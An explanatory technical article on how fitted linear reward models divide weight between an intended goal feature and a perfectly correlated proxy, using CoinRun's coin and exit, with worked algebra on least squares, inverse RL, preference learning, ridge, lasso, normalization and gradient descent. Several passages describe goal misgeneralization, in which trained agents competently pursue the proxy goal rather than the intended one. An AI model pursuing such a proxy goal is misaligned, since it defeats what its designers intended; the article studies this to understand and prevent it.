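# How linear reward models divide weight between an intended goal and a perfectly correlated proxy

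## A reward fitted to two features that always occur together

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to choose actions that earn a high total reward, which is a numerical score. The agent's policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each situation. A common way to define the reward is with a linear reward model, which multiplies each measurable property of a situation (a feature) by a number for how much it counts (its weight) and adds up the results. Researchers often do not know the right weights, so they estimate them from recorded rewards, demonstrations of good behaviour, or people's choices between two courses of action.

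When two features always occur together, the data determine their combined contribution to the reward but not how much each contributes. If the designer cares about only one of them, an error in how the weight is divided stays hidden until the features occur separately, when it may matter a great deal.

In one video game, an agent runs through training levels that each have one coin, always beside the exit. The designer wants the agent to collect coins, so the coin is the intended feature. The exit is the proxy feature because it accompanies the coin in every training level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents trained on a game of this kind, CoinRun, generally ran to the end of the level even when the coin was elsewhere.

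### One equation for two weights

Let z record what happened in a stretch of play: 1 if the agent got to the spot where coin and exit are, 0 if it did not. In training the intended feature equals a·z and the proxy equals b·z. The numbers a and b are the feature scales, and they depend on bookkeeping. One program may log a coin as 1, another as 100 points. Suppose the reward for arriving is c. A linear model with weight w_g on the coin and w_p on the exit predicts

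w_g·(a·z) + w_p·(b·z) = (a·w_g + b·w_p)·z,

and this matches the reward c·z in every training level exactly when

a·w_g + b·w_p = c.

This equation has two unknowns, so its solutions form a straight line on a chart with w_g on the horizontal axis and w_p on the vertical. The line meets the horizontal axis at c/a, where the coin contributes all of the predicted reward, and the vertical axis at c/b, where the exit contributes all of it. Adding k·(b, -a) to the weights, for any number k, gives another point on the line. The coin's contribution rises by k·a·b, the exit's falls by the same amount, and the training predictions stay the same. The vector (b, -a) is the undetermined direction. A feature's share is the fraction of the predicted training reward that it contributes, which is a·w_g/c for the coin and b·w_p/c for the exit. The two shares always add up to one. They are easier to compare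 than raw weights, because doubling a feature's scale halves the weight it needs for the same contribution.

With a = b = c = 1, four of the many solutions look like this:

| Weights (w_g, w_p) | Predicted reward, coin beside exit | Coin alone | Exit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, -1) | 1 | 2 | -1 |

The last row fits the training levels as well as the others do, even though it doubles the reward for the coin and penalizes the exit. A feature's share of the weight can therefore be negative or greater than one.

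More levels of the same kind do not help, and the algebra is short enough to work here in full. Suppose the fit minimizes squared error over n records, z_1 to z_n. The error on record i is c·z_i - (a·w_g + b·w_p)·z_i, so the total squared error is

(c - a·w_g - b·w_p)² · (z_1² + … + z_n²).

The weights appear only in the first factor. Adding a million more levels with the coin beside the exit makes the second factor larger but does not change the set of best weights. If the recorded rewards are noisy, more records improve the estimate of c and so locate the line more precisely, but they do not single out a point on it. A held-out test set from the same levels does not single one out either, because all four rows of the table score identically on it.

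### Where people fit such rewards

The simplest case is regression on recorded rewards. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) write the reward as features times weights, so that if the environment stays the same and only the reward changes, an agent can relearn the weights and reuse the rest of what it has learned. They treat relearning the weights as ordinary supervised learning. *Operator Deep Q-Learning* (2022) gives the standard least-squares formula for this step, which uses the inverse of the matrix of average feature products. For the coin and the exit, that matrix is the average of z² times a table with rows (a², ab) and (ab, b²). The table's determinant is a²b² - (ab)² = 0, so the matrix has no inverse. Software that returns weights anyway uses an additional rule to pick a point on the line, often the point with the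 smallest weights.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the program is given examples of behaviour but no rewards, and searches for a reward that would make the behaviour sensible. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as an example, with features such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. They define a policy's feature expectations as the average discounted total of each feature under that policy, and the policy's value is the weighted sum of these totals. In the coin levels, every policy has feature expectations a·m and b·m for some number m, so its value is (a·w_g + b·w_p)·m. If an expert heads for the coin, a·w_g + b·w_p must be positive. Its size, c, must come from a convention about the length of the weight vector or an assumption about how often the expert makes mistakes.

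Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. It finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of the expert's, and such a policy earns within ε of the expert's value under any weights whose absolute values sum to at most one. This guarantee covers all the solutions on the line, but only in the environment where the expert performed, so it does not extend to levels where the coin has been moved.

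*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether the weights can be recovered when two experts act under different dynamics. The test combines the experts' transition probabilities and the features into one matrix, and the weights can be recovered if no column is a linear combination of the others. If the exit column is b/a times the coin column, this condition is not met, whatever the experts do.

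Preference learning is the case with the widest current use. People, or another model, look at two options and pick the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical account of such choices, the probability of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards. For a linear reward with features g and p this is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-[w_g·(g_A - g_B) + w_p·(p_A - p_B)])).

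*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) fit such weights for a robot arm that carries a cup or a utensil past people and appliances, with features such as the distance to a laptop. In work on language models, the features are usually the output of a pretrained network without its last layer, and the reward weights form a new last layer. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse this arrangement in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. The linear theory assumes that the features are fixed, but Zhu and colleagues note that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, also allowed training to change them.

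Suppose the features of every compared pair differ by some multiple δ of (a, b). The formula becomes 1 / (1 + exp(-δ·(a·w_g + b·w_p))), and we can learn only the sum a·w_g + b·w_p from the choices. If δ is 1 and people prefer the run that reaches coin and exit about 73 percent of the time, the sum is about 1, and any split of it predicts 73 percent. Because the condition applies to differences between runs, it can hold even when a run has one feature without the other. For example, suppose a level has a spare coin away from the exit. Run A picks up the spare coin and then reaches the coin at the exit, for features (2, 1), while run B picks up the spare coin and stops, for (1, 0). Run B contains a coin without an exit, but the difference is still (1, 1), so the comparison gives no information about the split.

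Zhu and colleagues prove that the fitted weights approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, with an error that falls as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. But their measure of error is built from the feature differences between the compared options. For the coin and the exit, this measure equals a constant times |a·e_g + b·e_p|, where e_g and e_p are the errors in the two weights. It is zero for any error along (b, -a), however large, so the theorem does not limit how the fitted reward divides weight between the coin and the exit.

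*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of how much damage this can do. The two answers to a prompt differ by (1, 0) for all but one of N prompts, and by (-1/2, √3/2) for the one rare prompt. The true weights are α·(1/2, √3/2), which favour the first answer for every prompt. A learner that samples prompts at random will probably never draw the rare one. It then fits its comparisons with the length of the weight vector capped at α, and learns the weights (α, 0). These give the rare prompt a reward difference of -α/2 instead of the true +α/2, so the learner picks the worse answer. With α set to suit N, this happens with probability at least 1 - 2T/N for T comparisons, or 98 percent for 100 comparisons from 10,000 prompts. This is the coin problem with the axes rotated, since the comparisons cover only one direction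 and a side condition of the fit, here the cap, determines the weight in the other.

Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, but their weights become harder to separate as the correlation rises. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers a reward that mixes two normally distributed factors, say truthfulness and instruction-following, with weights α and 1 - α. Most of the information about α comes from comparisons in which one answer does better on one factor and worse on the other. When the factors have correlation ρ, these make up 1/2 - arcsin(ρ)/π of all comparisons, which is half at ρ = 0, about 14 percent at 0.9, under 5 percent at 0.99 and none at 1.

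Switching from one familiar type of feedback to another does not help either. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that when the person makes no mistakes, demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops all reduce to requiring that the better course of action have the higher weighted feature total. In the coin levels, this requires only that a·w_g + b·w_p not be negative, which allows half the plane of possible weights rather than just a line. They conclude that some ambiguity comes from the environment, and that resolving it requires a different environment rather than more feedback from the same one.

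An exception arises when people also give the reason for their preference. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked people which of two drives by a simulated car they preferred and which feature was most responsible. They modeled the probability of naming a feature as depending on that feature's own contribution to the difference in reward between the drives. An answer of "the coin" therefore gives evidence about the split even if the coin and the exit have always occurred together, provided that the person can report the reason correctly.

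### Goal misgeneralization, and two uses of the linear model

Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco and colleagues define it formally by two conditions. The policy earns little reward in the new environment, and its behaviour there is more probable under a model of agents pursuing some goal than under a model of arbitrary policies. The second condition excludes an agent that simply gets stuck. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and add that the system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal. Their definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) attributes the danger to the rarity of training situations in which the proxy and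 true goal diverge, since a policy that pursues the proxy is then nearly optimal. The coin levels contain no such situations, so a policy that pursues the proxy is exactly optimal there.

The linear model is a literal description when an engineer has fitted w_g and w_p. The weights are then stored numbers, the solutions lie exactly on a line, and a bad split between the weights means that the reward function itself is wrong. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, use the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that predicts held-out preferences well but produces poor behaviour when an agent optimizes it. They distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, where the true reward is available throughout training.

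The other use of a linear reward model is to describe an agent's behaviour, as with the CoinRun agents. Their reward was correct, giving 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. Training adjusted a neural network that turns pixels into actions, and that network contains no w_g or w_p to look up. Saying that such an agent puts its weight on the exit means that a linear reward weighted that way would produce its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues draw a similar comparison with inverse reinforcement learning, where several rewards may explain the same behaviour in training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

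The analogy assumes that the policy is consistent enough for some reward to summarize it, and that a weighted sum of coin and exit is a fair summary. Even then, behaviour reveals less than a fitted reward does, because doubling both weights leaves the best policy unchanged. The analogy therefore applies only to each feature's share of the total weight.

It also assumes that the whole agent uses one set of weights, and there is evidence against this. The CoinRun agents had two trained parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, but the actor moved the agent through the wall in all 114 trials in which the agent reached it. The critic had learned the proxy "the wall" and the actor had learned "rightward", neither of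 which is quite the same as "the exit".

The largest assumption is that training picks one of the many goals that fit the data, roughly as a fitting procedure picks a point on the line. Shah and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's inductive biases, meaning its built-in leanings towards some solutions, and to chance effects such as the random starting values of its parameters. Langosco and colleagues expect models to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is simpler or brings more frequent reward. A two-weight model has no direct counterpart to simplicity, and the nearest things are the scales a and b, the starting weights and the rule that selects among solutions.

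## How minimum-norm and regularized fits divide the weight

When every weight vector on a line fits the training data equally well, fitting software usually returns the one with the smallest weights or adds a penalty on large weights to the training error. In both cases, the split of weight between coin and exit depends on how the software measures the size of a weight vector and on the feature scales a and b. Results below without a citation are short calculations from the training equation a·w_g + b·w_p = c, where a, b and c are positive.

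### The Euclidean norm

The usual measure of size is the Euclidean norm, √(w_g² + w_p²), which is the distance from the origin on the chart of weights. The minimum-norm solution is therefore the point on the line closest to the origin, and the shortest path from the origin meets the line at a right angle. The line runs along the undetermined direction (b, -a). The vector (a, b) is perpendicular to it, because a·b + b·(-a) = 0, so the solution must be t·(a, b) for some number t. Putting this into the training equation gives t·(a² + b²) = c, and hence

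w = c·(a, b) / (a² + b²).

Multiplying each weight by its feature's scale and dividing by c gives a share of a²/(a² + b²) for the coin and b²/(a² + b²) for the exit.

The scales appear squared because a feature with larger values gets a larger weight, which then multiplies those larger values. With a = 1, b = 3 and c = 1, the weights are (0.1, 0.3), so the coin contributes 0.1 and the exit contributes 0.3·3 = 0.9. With equal scales, each contributes half. The formula gives the same split whichever feature the designer intended.

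Ridge regression minimizes the squared error plus λ·(w_g² + w_p²), where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Let s stand for a·w_g + b·w_p, the reward that the model predicts for reaching coin and exit, and let Z stand for z_1² + … + z_n². In this notation the squared error is Z·(c - s)². For any given s, the best choice is the shortest weight vector that produces it, s·(a, b)/(a² + b²), and its squared length is s²/(a² + b²). What remains is to minimize

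Z·(c - s)² + λ·s²/(a² + b²)

over s. Setting the derivative to zero gives

s = c · Z·(a² + b²) / (Z·(a² + b²) + λ).

So ridge lowers the total but keeps the shares. If a = 1, b = 3, c = 1 and Z = 100, a penalty of λ = 1000 halves the weights to (0.05, 0.15), and the exit still contributes 90 percent of the total. Collecting more records raises Z and brings s back towards c, but doesn't change the split. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) states that a ridge solution is always a combination of the rows of the data matrix, and that it becomes the minimum-norm fit as λ goes to zero. In the coin levels every row is a multiple of (a, b), so the ridge weights are too.

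The argument requires only that the training loss depend on the weights through s alone, so it also holds for the logistic loss used in preference learning. It also explains the weights (α, 0) in the example from Das and colleagues, because weight in a direction that the comparisons do not cover would use up some of the limited length without reducing the loss.

### Other norms

The Euclidean norm is one of the p-norms, which are defined as (|w_g|^p + |w_p|^p)^(1/p) for p of at least 1. Setting p = 1 gives the absolute-value norm, |w_g| + |w_p|. As p grows without limit, the p-norm approaches the maximum norm, which is the larger of |w_g| and |w_p|. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) studies minimum-norm fits across this family, partly because popular optimizers such as Adam can arrive at them without an explicit penalty.

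For p strictly between 1 and infinity, the division follows from one condition. At the minimum, the rate at which |w_g|^p + |w_p|^p grows with each weight must be proportional to that feature's scale. Otherwise one could move some of the predicted reward from one feature to the other and make the norm smaller. In symbols, for some number μ,

p·w_g^(p-1) = μ·a and p·w_p^(p-1) = μ·b.

The coin's weight is therefore proportional to a^(1/(p-1)), and its contribution a·w_g is proportional to a^(p/(p-1)). The exponent p/(p-1) is known as the dual exponent q, the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. The shares are

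a^q / (a^q + b^q) for the coin and b^q / (a^q + b^q) for the exit.

*Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) uses the same optimality conditions for fits with many features. The table shows how the rule divides the weight when the exit's scale is three times the coin's and when it is only 10 percent larger.

| Norm | p | q | Weights (w_g, w_p) for a = 1, b = 3, c = 1 | Exit's share, b = 3a | Exit's share, b = 1.1a |
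|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute-value | 1 | ∞ | (0, 0.333) | 100% | 100% |
| | 1.5 | 3 | (0.036, 0.321) | 96% | 57% |
| Euclidean | 2 | 2 | (0.1, 0.3) | 90% | 55% |
| | 3 | 1.5 | (0.161, 0.280) | 84% | 54% |
| Maximum | ∞ | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 75% | 52% |

Under the maximum norm, the best choice is to set both weights to c/(a + b), so each feature contributes in proportion to its scale. Since q is never below 1, no norm in the family gives the smaller feature a larger share than this. If the exit has the larger scale, it therefore always contributes more than half of the total.

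### Lasso and the elastic net

The lasso adds the penalty λ·(|w_g| + |w_p|) to the squared error. Predicting one unit of reward takes a weight of 1/a on the coin or 1/b on the exit. Because the penalty depends only on total absolute weight, the lasso puts all the weight on the feature with the larger scale, however small the difference. When b is larger than a, the penalty also reduces the features' combined contribution per unit of their shared signal from c to c - λ/(2·Z·b), or to zero if the penalty is strong enough. Ahrens, Hansen and Schaffer (2019) explain the contrast with ridge geometrically in *lassopack*, a guide to a set of regression programs. The weight vectors up to a given absolute-value norm form a diamond with its corners on the axes, where one weight is zero, while those up to a given Euclidean norm form a disc, which has no corners.

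When a = b, the line of solutions touches the diamond along a whole edge. Any split with two nonnegative weights then has the same absolute sum, c/a, so the lasso has no unique answer. With a = b = c = 1, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all have an absolute sum of 1, while (2, -1) also fits but has an absolute sum of 3.

In *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, Tibshirani (2012) proves that a lasso problem has either one solution or infinitely many. If the penalty is positive, all solutions make the same training predictions, their weights have the same sum of absolute values, and no two give a feature opposite signs. Multiple solutions have probability zero when the feature values come from a continuous distribution, but they can occur with discrete features, such as a 0-or-1 record of whether the agent reached a coin. Tibshirani ran two algorithms on one lasso problem with five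 observations and ten features, and one gave the fourth feature a weight of 0.497 while the other gave it zero. If the coin and exit features have equal scales, the learned goal can likewise depend on which software package the engineer uses.

Zou and Hastie (2005) introduced the elastic net, which combines the absolute and squared penalties, in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. They prove that identical features get identical weights under any strictly convex penalty. A penalty is strictly convex if its value halfway between any two different weight vectors is below the average of its values at the two. The elastic net's penalty is strictly convex whenever its squared part is positive, so when a = b, even a vanishingly small squared penalty gives the coin and exit half the weight each. *Multiple Equivalent Solutions for the Lasso* (2017) uses an elastic net of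 this kind to find what it calls the maximal lasso solution, the one that uses all of the tied features.

For features that are similar but not identical, Zou and Hastie give a bound. If two standardized features have correlation ρ and their weights have the same sign, the weights differ by at most

(|y|₁ / λ₂) · √(2·(1 - ρ)),

where |y|₁ is the sum of the absolute outcomes and λ₂ is the strength of the squared penalty. The square root is 0.45 at a correlation of 0.9, 0.14 at 0.99 and zero at 1. They call this the grouping effect, and they wanted it for genetics. Genes in the same biological pathway are often highly correlated, and the lasso tends to keep one of them arbitrarily when researchers would like to see the whole group. A designer who wants an agent to pursue only the coin has the opposite need, and for that designer the grouping effect guarantees that the exit gets weight.

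With unequal scales, the elastic net's division lies between those of ridge and lasso. Suppose a = 1, b = 3, and both penalties are weak enough that the predicted reward stays at about 1. Solving for the weights as before gives the exit a share of 0.9 + 0.3·(λ₁/λ₂), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the strengths of the absolute and squared penalties. As λ₁ increases from zero to a third of λ₂, the exit's share rises from ridge's 90 percent to 100 percent. For larger λ₁, the coin's weight stays at zero.

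None of these penalties gives perfectly correlated features weights of opposite sign, but a weak penalty can do so when the correlation is imperfect. In *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression*, Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues (2008) fit a lasso to records of 442 diabetes patients, in which two blood measurements had a correlation of 0.90. As they relaxed the penalty, the two weights grew rapidly in opposite directions, and their effects on the predictions largely cancelled out. They warn that predictions may become unstable if the two measurements are related differently in new data.

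### Several copies of the proxy

Software often records one event in several ways. A game might log the exit tile, the end wall and a flag for finishing the level, all of which change together in training. Suppose k features each equal b·z. The minimum Euclidean-norm fit still makes every weight proportional to its feature's scale, so each copy contributes in proportion to b², and the exit's total share is

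k·b² / (a² + k·b²).

This equals the share of a single exit feature with scale √k·b. If the coin and exit features have equal scales, having nine copies of the exit feature instead of one raises the exit's total share from 50 to 90 percent, just as tripling the scale of a single copy would. Copies of the coin feature raise the coin's share in the same way.

For a general p-norm, k copies act like one feature of scale k^(1/q)·b. Under the maximum norm this scale is k·b, so copies count for even more than under the Euclidean norm. Under the absolute-value norm it is b, because splitting a weight among copies leaves the absolute sum unchanged. Adding a redundant column to the data can therefore change the reward learned with ridge, but it can affect lasso only by adding to the number of tied solutions.

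### Units and standardization

Suppose the exit's value is 3 and a programmer logs each coin as 100 instead of 1. Under the Euclidean norm, the coin's share rises from 1/10 to 10,000/10,009, or about 99.9 percent. The minimum-norm fit predicts the training rewards exactly in both cases. When ordinary least squares has a unique solution, rescaling a feature doesn't change its share, because its weight shrinks by the same factor as the feature grows. Ahrens and colleagues point out that the lasso lacks this invariance, and ridge lacks it too.

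The standard remedy is to standardize each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Hesterberg and colleagues note that ridge users scale their variables to variance 1 so that the original units do not affect the penalty. In the coin levels, the standard deviations of a·z and b·z are a and b times that of z, so standardizing turns both features into the same column of numbers. The result is an even split under every p-norm with p above 1 and a tie under the lasso. Dividing by the largest value or by the range has the same effect here. Standardizing removes the effect of arbitrary units, but the half of the reward it gives the proxy is also a product of convention.

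When features are not perfectly correlated, the choice among these methods starts to matter. In *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, Larsson and Wallin (2025) fit the lasso to four public datasets, once after standardizing the features and once after dividing each feature by its largest absolute value. On one dataset, the five features with the largest weights after standardizing had zero weight under the other method.

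How often a binary feature occurs also affects its weight. In one of Larsson and Wallin's simulations, twenty of a thousand binary features had a true weight of 1. When the features were left unscaled, the lasso consistently gave zero weight to the one that was present in 99 percent of observations. Larsson and Wallin also consider mixed feature types, which would apply if the coin is recorded as 0 or 1 and the proxy is continuous, like distance travelled. If an evenly balanced binary feature is left unscaled beside a standardized continuous one, the lasso implicitly treats a switch from 0 to 1 as comparable to a change of four standard deviations in the continuous feature. They describe normalization as building in an assumption about how strongly to penalize each kind of feature.

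An engineer can also set that belief on purpose. Larsson and Wallin show that dividing a feature by a number has the same effect as multiplying the penalty on its absolute weight by that number, or the penalty on its squared weight by the number's square. If a = b, a squared penalty 99 times as heavy on the exit as on the coin gives the coin 99 percent of the reward. But the engineer must already know which feature is the proxy to choose which one to penalize more.

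### Signal bleed with many features

The squared-scale rule extends to any number of features that the training data cannot tell apart. Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, work out a case with n evenly spaced training points between 0 and 1 and d Fourier features. Feature 0 is constant, and feature k is a wave that completes k cycles over the interval. Feature n completes exactly one cycle between neighboring training points, so it has the same value at all of them and cannot be distinguished from the constant there. The same is true of features 2n, 3n and so on. In signal processing, features that agree at every sampled point but differ in between are called aliases. With 10 training points and 100 features, the constant has nine aliases.

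Suppose the true function is the constant 1 and there is no noise. The coefficients of the constant and its aliases must add up to 1, just as the contributions of coin and exit must add up to c. All other features are perpendicular to the data at the training points and get a coefficient of zero. Let v_0 be the scale of the true feature, v_1 to v_m the scales of its aliases, and V the sum v_0² + v_1² + … + v_m². Muthukumar and colleagues show that the minimum Euclidean-norm fit gives each feature in the group the coefficient v_j²/V. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that the shortest weight vector with a given total contribution is proportional to the scales.

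The fraction of the true signal that remains on the true feature is its survival,

v_0² / (v_0² + v_1² + … + v_m²),

which for a single alias is the coin's share, a²/(a² + b²). If all the scales are equal, survival is n/d. That is 10 percent in the example, and it falls towards zero if the number of features grows while the number of training points stays fixed. Muthukumar and colleagues say that the signal bleeds into its aliases.

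Contamination measures what the bled signal does at new points, where the aliases no longer match the constant. There they add waves that average out to zero and are uncorrelated with one another. Contamination is the standard deviation of this unwanted part, or the square root of the sum of the squared alias coefficients:

C = √(v_1⁴ + … + v_m⁴) / V.

(The formula printed in the paper has squares in place of the fourth powers. The two versions agree when every alias has scale 1, but for other scales only the one with fourth powers follows from the definition.) With nine aliases at a coefficient of 0.1 each, C is 0.3. The model fits the training points perfectly, but its mean squared error at new points is (1 - 0.1)² + 0.3² = 0.9, only slightly below the error of 1 from always predicting zero.

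In this example, 90 percent of the signal has bled away, but contamination is only 0.3 because the nine errors partly cancel. This cancellation depends on the aliases differing from one another, as well as from the constant, on new inputs. If they were instead nine copies of the exit feature, they would still match one another in a new level, and their contributions would add up to the full 0.9.

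Unequal scales can prevent the bleeding. Suppose there are 500 training points and 11,000 features, and the ten lowest frequencies share half of the total squared scale. By the survival formula, a signal at one of those frequencies keeps about 98 percent of its strength, compared with 4.5 percent under equal scales. Muthukumar and colleagues fit a step-shaped function with the same numbers of points and features, and found that a strong preference for low frequencies approximated it well, while weaker preferences let the signal bleed. They stress that the favoured features must represent the true signal well, and that this must be true before anyone collects training data.

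Bleeding also has a benefit, which explains the word "harmless" in the paper's title. Noise in the training data spreads over the aliases just as signal does. When the features have equal scales, the error from fitting noise of variance σ² falls to σ²·n/d. A fit that dilutes noise this well also dilutes any signal in those features.

Methods that minimize the absolute-value norm need features that are not too alike. Muthukumar and colleagues found that minimizing this norm did much better than minimizing the Euclidean norm, but they tested it on independent, normally distributed features, with 5,000 data points and 500 features that mattered. One guarantee their paper cites, for a related method that adds features one at a time, requires the largest correlation between any two features to be below 1/(2r - 1), where r is the number of features that matter. If only the coin matters, the limit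 is 1, and the guarantee does not apply because the correlation between coin and exit is exactly 1.

Ridge does not restore the lost signal either. Muthukumar and colleagues show that a ridge fit is equivalent to a minimum-norm fit with one extra feature for each training record, which has no effect on predictions at new points. For a single record with z = 1, the extra feature has scale √λ, so the coin contributes a fraction a²/(a² + b² + λ) of c and the exit contributes b²/(a² + b² + λ). With a = b = λ = 1, the coin, exit and extra feature each contribute a third of c. A stronger penalty reduces contamination by shrinking the exit's contribution, but it shrinks the coin's contribution in the same proportion.

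## How the optimizer and the starting weights change the division

Many reward models are fitted without a penalty on the weights. The engineer picks starting weights, runs an optimizer until the training error is small, and keeps the result. Where the weights end up on the line a·w_g + b·w_p = c then depends on where they started and which directions the optimizer can move them in. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018), a theoretical study of linear models, notes that changing the algorithm, or even one of its settings, can change the solution. As before, uncited results are short calculations for the coin and the exit.

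### Gradient descent from zero

Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to how fast the training error falls as that weight grows. Let s again stand for a·w_g + b·w_p, the predicted reward for reaching coin and exit, and Z for the sum of the squared records, so that the squared error is Z·(c - s)². This error falls at the rate 2·Z·(c - s)·a as w_g grows and at the rate 2·Z·(c - s)·b as w_p grows. The learning rate η sets the size of the steps. With k short for 2·η·Z, one step adds

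k·(c - s)·a to w_g and k·(c - s)·b to w_p.

Both changes contain the factor k·(c - s), so every step is a multiple of (a, b). If the weights start at zero, they also remain a multiple of (a, b). The coin therefore contributes a²/(a² + b²) of the predicted reward after every step, which is its share in the minimum Euclidean-norm fit.

Each step also multiplies the remaining error c - s by 1 - k·(a² + b²). With a = 1, b = 3, c = 1 and k = 0.05, this factor is 0.5. The weights go from (0, 0) to (0.05, 0.15), then to (0.075, 0.225), and approach (0.1, 0.3). The predicted reward is 0.5 after the first step and 0.75 after the second, and it approaches 1. The exit contributes 90 percent of it after every step. Like a ridge penalty, stopping early therefore lowers the total without changing the split. The first step gives the same weights as the ridge fit with λ = 1000 in the earlier example.

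Training on one record at a time doesn't change the division, because each record's gradient is also a multiple of (a, b). Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) give a general argument for models trained with squared error in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*. If a method starts at zero and computes each new set of weights as a linear combination of gradients and earlier weights, the weights stay in the span of the data rows. The only exact fit in that span is the one with minimum Euclidean norm. This argument covers stochastic gradient descent, momentum and the conjugate gradient method.

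### Weights inherited from the start

Suppose an engineer first fits the reward on levels that have an exit but no coin, then continues on levels where the two always occur together. The second stage starts with weight already on the exit. Its steps are still multiples of (a, b), so they cannot remove the difference the first stage left.

The shortfall is c minus the reward that the starting weights predict. Gradient descent keeps each feature's starting contribution and divides the shortfall between the features in the ratio a² to b². If a = b = c = 1 and the starting weights are (0, 0.6), the shortfall is 0.4. Each weight gains 0.2, so the weights end at (0.2, 0.8).

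If the weights start at (0, 1), the shortfall is zero. The exit already predicts the reward perfectly, so every gradient is zero and the coin's weight stays at 0, however many levels the engineer adds. If they start at (0, 1.4), the shortfall is -0.4, so both weights fall by 0.2 and end at (-0.2, 1.2). The fitted model penalizes coins, even though every level with a coin had a reward of 1.

The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) states that gradient descent on linear regression converges, in the limit of tiny steps, to the exact fit closest to the starting weights in Euclidean distance. When the weights start at zero, that fit is the minimum-norm solution.

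Random starting values have the same effect on a smaller scale. If both weights start at independent random values with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a = b = c = 1, the coin's final share has a mean of one half and a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Two runs that differ only in their random seeds can therefore produce somewhat different goals from the same levels.

### Weight decay

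Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each step. In its simplest form it multiplies them by 1 - η·λ before adding the gradient step, where λ is the decay strength. To see what this does to an inherited difference, consider

D = b·w_g - a·w_p,

which measures the position of the weights along the undetermined direction (b, -a). A gradient step changes D by a multiple of b·a - a·b, which is zero. Decay multiplies D by 1 - η·λ. After T steps at a constant learning rate, roughly a fraction exp(-η·λ·T) of the inherited difference remains, and the weights approach the ridge solution, where D is zero.

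This can take a long time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical decay strength for training language models. At a learning rate of 0.0003, each step then removes 0.003 percent of D. Starting from (0, 0.6) with a = b = c = 1, and ignoring the slight fall in the total, the weights would be as follows:

| Steps | Inherited difference remaining | Weights (w_g, w_p) |
|---|---|---|
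| 1,000 | 97% | (0.21, 0.79) |
| 23,000 | 50% | (0.35, 0.65) |
| 100,000 | 5% | (0.485, 0.515) |

A short round of further training removes little of what the model inherited from its starting weights. The total decay depends on λ times the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so if the learning rate falls during training, the decay slows too.

Some engineers instead apply decay towards the starting weights, to keep a model close to an earlier version. Let u be the current weights minus the starting weights. It begins at (0, 0), gradient steps add multiples of (a, b) to it, and decay shrinks it without changing its direction. So u is always a multiple of (a, b), and D never changes. With this kind of decay, weights that start at (0, 1) stay there.

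### The same update in animal learning

In 1972 the Yale psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a model of classical conditioning, the process by which an animal learns that a cue, such as a light, predicts an outcome, such as food. Each cue X has an associative strength V_X. When cues and food occur together on a trial, the strength of each cue present changes by

α_X·β·(c - V_total).

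Here α_X is the salience of the cue, β is a learning rate that depends on the food, c (which psychologists usually write as λ) is the most conditioning the food can support, and V_total is the summed strength of all the cues present. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the change in a cue's strength depends on how surprising the food is given all the cues present, whereas earlier models computed it from that cue's strength alone.

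This is gradient descent on squared error, written in terms of each feature's contribution to the predicted reward instead of its weight. That contribution, a·w_g for the coin or b·w_p for the exit, corresponds to associative strength. A gradient step adds k·(c - s)·a to the coin's weight, so it adds k·(c - s)·a² to the coin's contribution. The salience α corresponds to a² for the coin and b² for the exit, and β corresponds to k.

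Psychologists had names for both effects derived above. In overshadowing, a faint cue that always appears with a strong one gains little strength, even though it would have become a good predictor on its own. In the model, this happens because cues gain strength in proportion to their salience. If a tone is nine times as salient as a light and both start at zero, the tone gets 90 percent of the strength, the same share the exit gets when its scale is three times the coin's.

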